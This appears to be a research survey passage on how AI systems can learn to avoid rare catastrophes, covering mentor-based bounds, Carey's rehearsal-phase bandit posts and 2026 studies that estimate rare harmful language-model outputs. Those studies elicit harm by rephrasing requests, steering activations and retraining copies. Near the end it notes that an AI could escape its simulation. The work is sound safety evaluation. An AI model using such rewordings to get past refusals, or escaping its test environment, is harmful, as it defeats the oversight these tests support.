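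Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) also combines Bayesian beliefs with a mentor, so it faces the same objection about the prior. Its agent is cautious because it is pessimistic about the world. According to Plaut and colleagues, the paper's guarantee on reward, unlike theirs, measures the agent's performance only in the states it reaches. Protection against traps therefore has to come from a separate safety result.

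In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021), Cohen, Catt and Hutter argue that agents that explore enough to become optimal in every environment risk destruction. The Heaven or Hell problem shows why, since an agent that must eventually find the best policy in every possible world must at some point try possibly fatal actions.

Kosoy makes a similar point about standard learning algorithms, which treat earlier disasters as given when they measure regret. If they are general enough, they eventually enter every trap they encounter. Her player avoids this because the advisor sometimes takes the best action and never takes a fatal one. The player can therefore skip any action the advisor would never take without missing the best policy.

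### A fallible mentor

A player who perfectly matches an unsafe mentor is also unsafe. A mentor who runs a risk of 1 in 10,000 per round has a chance of about e^(−100) of surviving a million rounds. For a 99% chance, the risk would have to be no more than about 1 in 100 million per round. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes uses of AI need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that people should perhaps avoid an application if no such mentor exists.

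Occasional slips break the assumption that the mentor follows a fixed policy. Suppose the mentor in the cut-off example gives a single wrong answer, far from the cut-off, and the player records it. The wrong action can then pass step 3 at any measurement within 0.0001 of the recorded one, or about 200 of the million inputs. The familiarity check no longer protects the player at those inputs, so the player is safe there only if the learned policy does not recommend the wrong action.

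Kosoy's method is even less tolerant of advisor mistakes. The player considers only whether the advisor might ever take an action, not how often. If the hypotheses allow an advisor to take a fatal action once in a million rounds, the player will treat that action as safe and may take it whenever the current plan recommends it.

### Misleading similarity

Step 3 is reliable only if its measure of distance is. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that if cancer risk jumps for any spot larger than 3 mm, size in millimetres is a misleading measure of similarity near that threshold. A better description of the X-ray would place spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm far apart. The player must be able to find the distance from a new input to the nearest relevant example, but doesn't have to know the full description.

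In the cut-off example, about 200 of the million measurements lie within 0.0001 of the cut-off, where wrong actions can pass the familiarity check. If local generalization holds with L = 1, each wrong action there adds a risk of at most 0.01%. If each is fatal half the time, five of them leave the player with a 3% chance of survival. The check would give no warning, because all these measurements look familiar.

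Software for detecting unfamiliar inputs exists, but Plaut and colleagues say it is unknown whether the distances it uses satisfy local generalization. In a follow-up paper, they call reliable detection a major open problem.

### A danger the mentor does not know about

Because the player never sees payoffs, the same sequence of actions meets the regret bound for every kind of harm that satisfies local generalization. If the mentor avoids a danger out of habit, without knowing that it exists, the player will avoid it nearly as well. The player has no protection from dangers that the mentor's habits don't prevent.

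In the modified virus example, suppose the mentor runs the five procedures because nobody suspects that the virus can spread through the air. The player learns to run them too and has zero regret, even though 50 runs still carry a 9.2% risk of disaster. Kosoy's theorem rules out this case by assuming a sane advisor, who avoids every trap, including undiscovered ones.

The danger may also come from something the player doesn't measure. If a hospital's drug supply becomes contaminated, patients' measurements look the same as before, so the player keeps giving the usual treatment without asking the mentor. A few patients who fall ill but recover could warn the player. In both of Plaut and colleagues' models, however, the player learns only from the mentor's answers, so the guarantees don't use such near misses. In the follow-up, they suggest studying players who can learn from bad but survivable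 experiences, as people become more careful about food after serious food poisoning.

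## Learning about rare catastrophes in a rehearsal phase

A trainee pilot can crash a flight simulator many times before flying with passengers. A player with a simulator can likewise make fatal mistakes before deployment and learn what causes them, whereas the player in Plaut and colleagues' work learns from a mentor during deployment. But a disaster that is rare in real flights is just as rare in a simulator that copies them faithfully.

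Ryan Carey's posts *Online Learning 2* (29 October 2016) and *Online Learning 3* (14 November 2016) address this problem, based on an idea of Jessica Taylor's. Both appeared on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. *Online Learning 2* divides play into a rehearsal phase and a deployment phase. During rehearsal, the player may pull any arm, because the trials are simulations or because human overseers only review what the arm would do. The player then picks one arm for deployment, and only that arm's performance counts.

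Carey builds on Paul Christiano's *Learning with Catastrophes*, which defines a catastrophe as an event people are unwilling to accept even once, such as a self-driving car speeding through a residential area and hitting a pedestrian.

### How many trials it takes to see a rare event

If an event has probability q in each trial, the chance that n independent trials all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ, or about e^(−qn). This chance falls to 5% after about 3/q trials, so the player needs about 3 million trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million event at least once, and about 3 billion for a one-in-a-billion event. Measuring the probability to within about 10% takes roughly 100/q trials, because the player has to see the event about 100 times.

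By the same rule, after 3 million trials without a catastrophe, the player can be 95% confident only that the risk is below one in a million per trial. If the risk were just below that, a billion uses would still cause about 1,000 catastrophes. When the arms are unrelated, the player needs this many trials for each arm.

A few trials can miss a language model's rare failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to several models trained to refuse them. Llama 3.1 8B responded harmfully to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, but gave at least one harmful response to 74% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times.

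### Sampling where the danger may lie

In the October post, each trial involves an input x, such as a traffic situation, and an arm i, which is a way of responding to inputs. The model uses the following quantities:

- p(x) is the probability of input x in deployment, which the player knows.
- R(x, i) is the reward, between 0 and b.
- C(x, i) is the chance of a catastrophe, between 0 and 1.
- τ is the risk tolerance. The payoff is R(x, i) − C(x, i)/τ, so a catastrophe costs 1/τ.
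- ε is how far the chosen arm's mean payoff may fall below the best arm's, and δ is the accepted chance of missing that target.

With K arms and inputs drawn from p, a standard method needs a number of trials of order

K × (b + 1/τ)² × ln(1/δ)/ε².

The squared term comes from Hoeffding's inequality, since payoffs range from −1/τ to b. If the loss from a catastrophe is a million times the gain from a good round, the square is about a trillion.

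Importance sampling avoids this by drawing dangerous inputs more often and correcting for it. Suppose one input in a million is catastrophic, but the player rehearses with a distribution that makes it one in ten. Each catastrophe in rehearsal then counts as 1/100,000 of a catastrophe. A thousand trials produce about 100 catastrophes, and 100 × 0.00001/1,000 gives the correct estimate of one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 million trials to produce as many catastrophes.

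To do this, the player needs some idea of where the danger lies. Let qᵢ be the distribution of inputs among the catastrophes that arm i would cause in deployment. The player doesn't know qᵢ but has a guess, q̂ᵢ, and a constant a such that

q̂ᵢ(x) ≥ qᵢ(x)/a for every input x.

If a is 10, for example, the guess gives every dangerous input at least a tenth of its proper share. In each trial, the player draws one input x from p to measure reward and another input x′ from q̂ᵢ to measure risk. The arm's score is

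R(x, i) − min(a(ε + b), p(x′)C(x′, i)/(τq̂ᵢ(x′))).

The second expression in the brackets is the penalty after the importance-sampling correction, and a(ε + b) is a cap on it. Scores now range from −a(ε + b) to b, so the number of trials is of order

K × (b + a(ε + b))² × ln(1/δ)/ε².

The risk tolerance τ no longer appears in the bound. With b = 1, ε = 0.1, 1/τ = 1,000,000 and a = 10, the squared term is 12² = 144 instead of a trillion, so the bound is about 7 billion times smaller. For two arms and δ = 5%, leaving out the constant, the bound falls from 600 trillion trials to 86,000.

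The saving depends on the quality of the guess:

| a | Squared term with the guess | Reduction in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 144 | 7 billion times |
| 100 | 12,321 | 81 million times |
| 1,000 | 1.2 million | 820,000 times |
| 1 million | 1.2 trillion | None |

### Why the cap does not make a dangerous arm acceptable

The cap hides how bad the worst arms are, but it never makes one look good enough to choose. Suppose every arm earns a reward of 1, the guess draws dangerous inputs 10% of the time, and the other numbers stay the same, so the cap is 11.

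| Chance of catastrophe in deployment | Penalty per dangerous draw | Penalty after the cap | True mean payoff | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1 in a million | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 11 | −9 | −0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 11 | −999 | −0.1 |

In general, let r be an arm's true expected penalty. The corrected penalty for any one input is r × qᵢ/q̂ᵢ, which is at most ar. If r is at most ε + b, the cap never applies and the mean score is exactly right. If r is larger, every capped penalty is at least (ε + b) × qᵢ/q̂ᵢ. These average at least ε + b, so the arm's mean score is at most −ε.

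Carey assumes that at least one arm has no risk. That arm's mean score is at least 0, so an arm with a mean score of −ε or less is never within ε of the best. Any arm whose mean score is within ε of the best has an accurate mean score, and its true payoff is also within ε of the best.

The argument fails without a riskless arm. The last two arms in the table have equal scores, although one is 100 times as dangerous as the other, so the scores wouldn't help a player who had to choose between them. Carey points out that many AI systems can avoid catastrophes by doing nothing, but a self-driving car in traffic can't.

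Some risk can remain even when all the assumptions hold. In the example, the player might choose an arm with a catastrophe risk of almost one in ten million over an otherwise equally rewarding arm with none, because their payoffs differ by less than ε. Over a million rounds of deployment, that is nearly a 10% chance of catastrophe. Choosing a much smaller τ fixes this and does not increase the number of trials in the bound.

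### Whether simple checks would do as well

A commenter on *Online Learning 2* suggested that the player could get a similar result by pulling an arm repeatedly on inputs from the guess and rejecting the arm if a catastrophe occurs. The number of trials would then be proportional to *a* instead of *a*².

If every input is either certainly catastrophic for an arm or harmless, each draw from the guess has at least a 1/a chance of revealing the danger. By the counting rule, about 3a trials, or 30 when a is 10, are then enough to reject a dangerous arm with 95% confidence. The player also needs a couple of hundred ordinary trials to estimate the arm's reward. The corresponding figure in the capped method's bound is about 43,000 trials per arm.

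Taylor replied that the square is almost certainly unnecessary and that a better analysis could remove it. She also said that the capped method improves on the simple check by weighing risk against reward. The simple check rejects every arm that can cause a catastrophe, even one with a risk of one in 10²⁰, because the guess makes that arm's dangerous inputs common in rehearsal.

The bound for ordinary sampling is even looser. In the example, a risk below one in ten million reduces an arm's mean payoff by less than ε, so the player only has to detect larger risks. That takes about 30 million ordinary trials per arm by the counting rule, far fewer than the 300 trillion in the bound. With simple checks in both cases, the guess therefore reduces the number of trials by a factor of about a million, not 7 billion. If each trial takes a few minutes of human review, the trials with the guess still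 take only an afternoon, while ordinary sampling is impractical.

### Random checks during deployment

A separate rehearsal works only if the player knows what inputs to expect. *Online Learning 3* drops this requirement and lets an adversary set each arm's reward and risk anew in every round. Rehearsal and deployment now alternate, with each round going as follows:

1. The player chooses a probability of picking each arm, and a probability of checking each arm if picked.
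2. The adversary, who knows the probabilities of picking each arm, sets the rewards and risks.
3. The player picks an arm and decides at random whether to check it. In a check, the player sees the reward and risk but earns nothing. Otherwise the player uses the arm for real and gets the payoff without seeing it.

The player chooses arms with Exp3, the randomized rule for adversarial bandits. Its regret bound is proportional to the range of possible losses, so the player again caps the penalty, this time at a number z. To make up, on average, for the rounds without checks, the player divides each check's result by the probability of checking.

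The ideal probability of checking an arm is C/(zτ), capped at 1. The player would then never use an arm for real when its expected penalty is above z, and the cap makes no difference below z. The player doesn't know C but has estimates of the ideal probabilities. These estimates are never too low, and over the game they add up to at most a constant H times the ideal total. The player also checks at least a fraction γ of the time.

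With γ = T^(−1/6) and z = T^(1/6), regret and the number of checks over T rounds are both of order T^(5/6) with high probability, however small τ is. For a million rounds, γ is 0.1, z is 10 and T^(5/6) is 100,000.

The constants in the regret bound are large. With two arms, H = 1 and 95% confidence, the bound is about 1.2 million over a million rounds, which is more than the million at most that a player would lose by checking every round and earning nothing. Over a trillion rounds, the bound is about 11% of the maximum possible loss. These figures include the checks at the minimum rate γ, which the post's explicit formula leaves out. Carey presents the result as a proof of concept and hopes to bring the bound close to T^(2/3), which is 10,000 for a million rounds.

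Estimating the checking probabilities is a more serious difficulty. Carey suggests a τ of about 10⁻²⁰. With z = 10, the player must then recognize, before each round, every arm whose risk exceeds 10⁻¹⁹. The player can't assume the worst either, because if all the arms the player picks are harmless, the ideal total is zero and the estimates must all be zero too. Overestimating only leads to extra checks, but a single underestimate can allow a catastrophe.

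### When the guess misses a danger

In the October post, the player has to know a as well as the guess. Suppose the player believes that a is 10, but the guess draws one arm's dangerous inputs only 0.1% of the time. If the arm earns 1 per round and causes a catastrophe once in 10,000 rounds, its true mean payoff is −99, but its mean score is 0.989 because the cap of 11 applies to only one draw in a thousand. If the guess leaves out the dangerous inputs entirely, the arm looks perfectly safe however many trials the player runs.

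Researchers studying language models have recently found ways to build the guess automatically. A model's responses to the same prompt vary at random, so the possible responses take the place of Carey's inputs. These researchers usually estimate how often one model fails and do not choose between arms.

Angell and colleagues build the guess by altering the model. They measure how its internal activity differs between safe and unsafe examples, then add that difference while the model runs, which makes harmful responses more common. They mix in some of the original model's behaviour so that every response it could give remains possible. After weighting, they need 10 to 20 times fewer responses than ordinary sampling; for example, 500 are enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000. Nobody has to design the guess by hand, but the method needs examples of the harm, access to the model's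 internals and another model to judge the responses. The estimate leaves out any harm that the judge fails to recognize.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, remove the need for examples. They retrain a copy of the model to increase something measurable that makes the failure more likely. If the failure is that an agent gains extra permissions and then deletes data, they might train the copy to issue delete commands more often. In their main test, each event was the appearance of a given token (a word or part of one) in the output, which is easy to verify. For probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, counting the computation used for training.

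The estimates are still rough. With 128 samples from GPT-2, a small language model, the 95th-percentile error for events rarer than one in ten million averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. Yang and colleagues also warn that the retrained copy may focus on a few ways of failing and neglect others. The samples can look consistent even then, because the neglected failures are the least likely to appear in them.

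Searching without a retrained copy can miss rare failures altogether. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a method that repeatedly makes a small edit to a generated text, then accepts or rejects it. When Yang and colleagues tested this method, it found no examples of events with verified probabilities below about one in 100,000.

### Estimates that need no guess

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model. They generate many responses at once and pause at intervals to group the unfinished ones by how likely they seem to become harmful. They then copy responses in sparse groups and drop some from crowded ones, adjusting the weights so that each group keeps its total probability. The estimate is unbiased however they form the groups, but a bad grouping makes it less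 efficient.

But an estimate that is right on average can still be wrong in almost every run. For an event with about a one in 80,000 chance of happening, random grouping estimated its probability as zero in 91% of runs. The best grouping in that test was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling.

The method has a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues widened the definition after sampling and reused the same responses. With the widest definition, two methods that rely on a guess underestimated the probability by about 60%, because their samples concentrated on the original kind of harm. The new method's error was between 1% and 14%, depending on the grouping.

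Carey's player also has to know how likely each input is in deployment. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) avoids this requirement with multilevel splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. If each of six steps has a 10% chance given the one before, the event has a probability of one in a million, but the player never has to estimate anything rarer than one in ten. The paper applies this method to the model's internal activity instead of its inputs, and replaces the exact input probabilities with a distribution fitted to that activity, so a poor fit biases the result.

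Parulekar and Liu also find that the best method depends on which errors matter more. Their method often did best when they penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalized underestimates much more heavily, an older method that tends to overestimate could do better. A player who fears catastrophe has reason to prefer the heavier penalty on underestimates, since a false alarm at worst leads the player to reject a useful arm.

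### When deployment differs from rehearsal

Deployment may produce failures that rehearsal was too short to reveal. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) predicts these failures by extrapolation. It estimates the probability P that each test query produces the harmful behaviour, converts it to a score of −ln(−ln P), and takes the ten highest scores. These scores tend to rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries, so extending the line predicts how likely the worst query in a much larger set is to produce the behaviour.

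When Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to predict the risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten. In tests of predicting the worst query, their method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The player can therefore forecast a failure without seeing one in rehearsal. But they assume that the test and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and ten scores are little evidence about a tail that might change shape.

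Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change the chance of a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each harmful request 25 times without trying to trick the model under test. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance that Microsoft's Phi-4 would respond harmfully was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the riskiest rewording. By the counting rule, a tester would need about 3 million tries to see a harmful response with the original wording, but only about 15 with the riskiest one.

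A simulation can also leave out the danger. If a simulation of the modified virus doesn't include spread through the air, all five procedures will look safe however many times the player runs them. Carey also notes that the approach depends on failures in rehearsal being harmless, which would no longer be true if an AI system could escape from its simulation.
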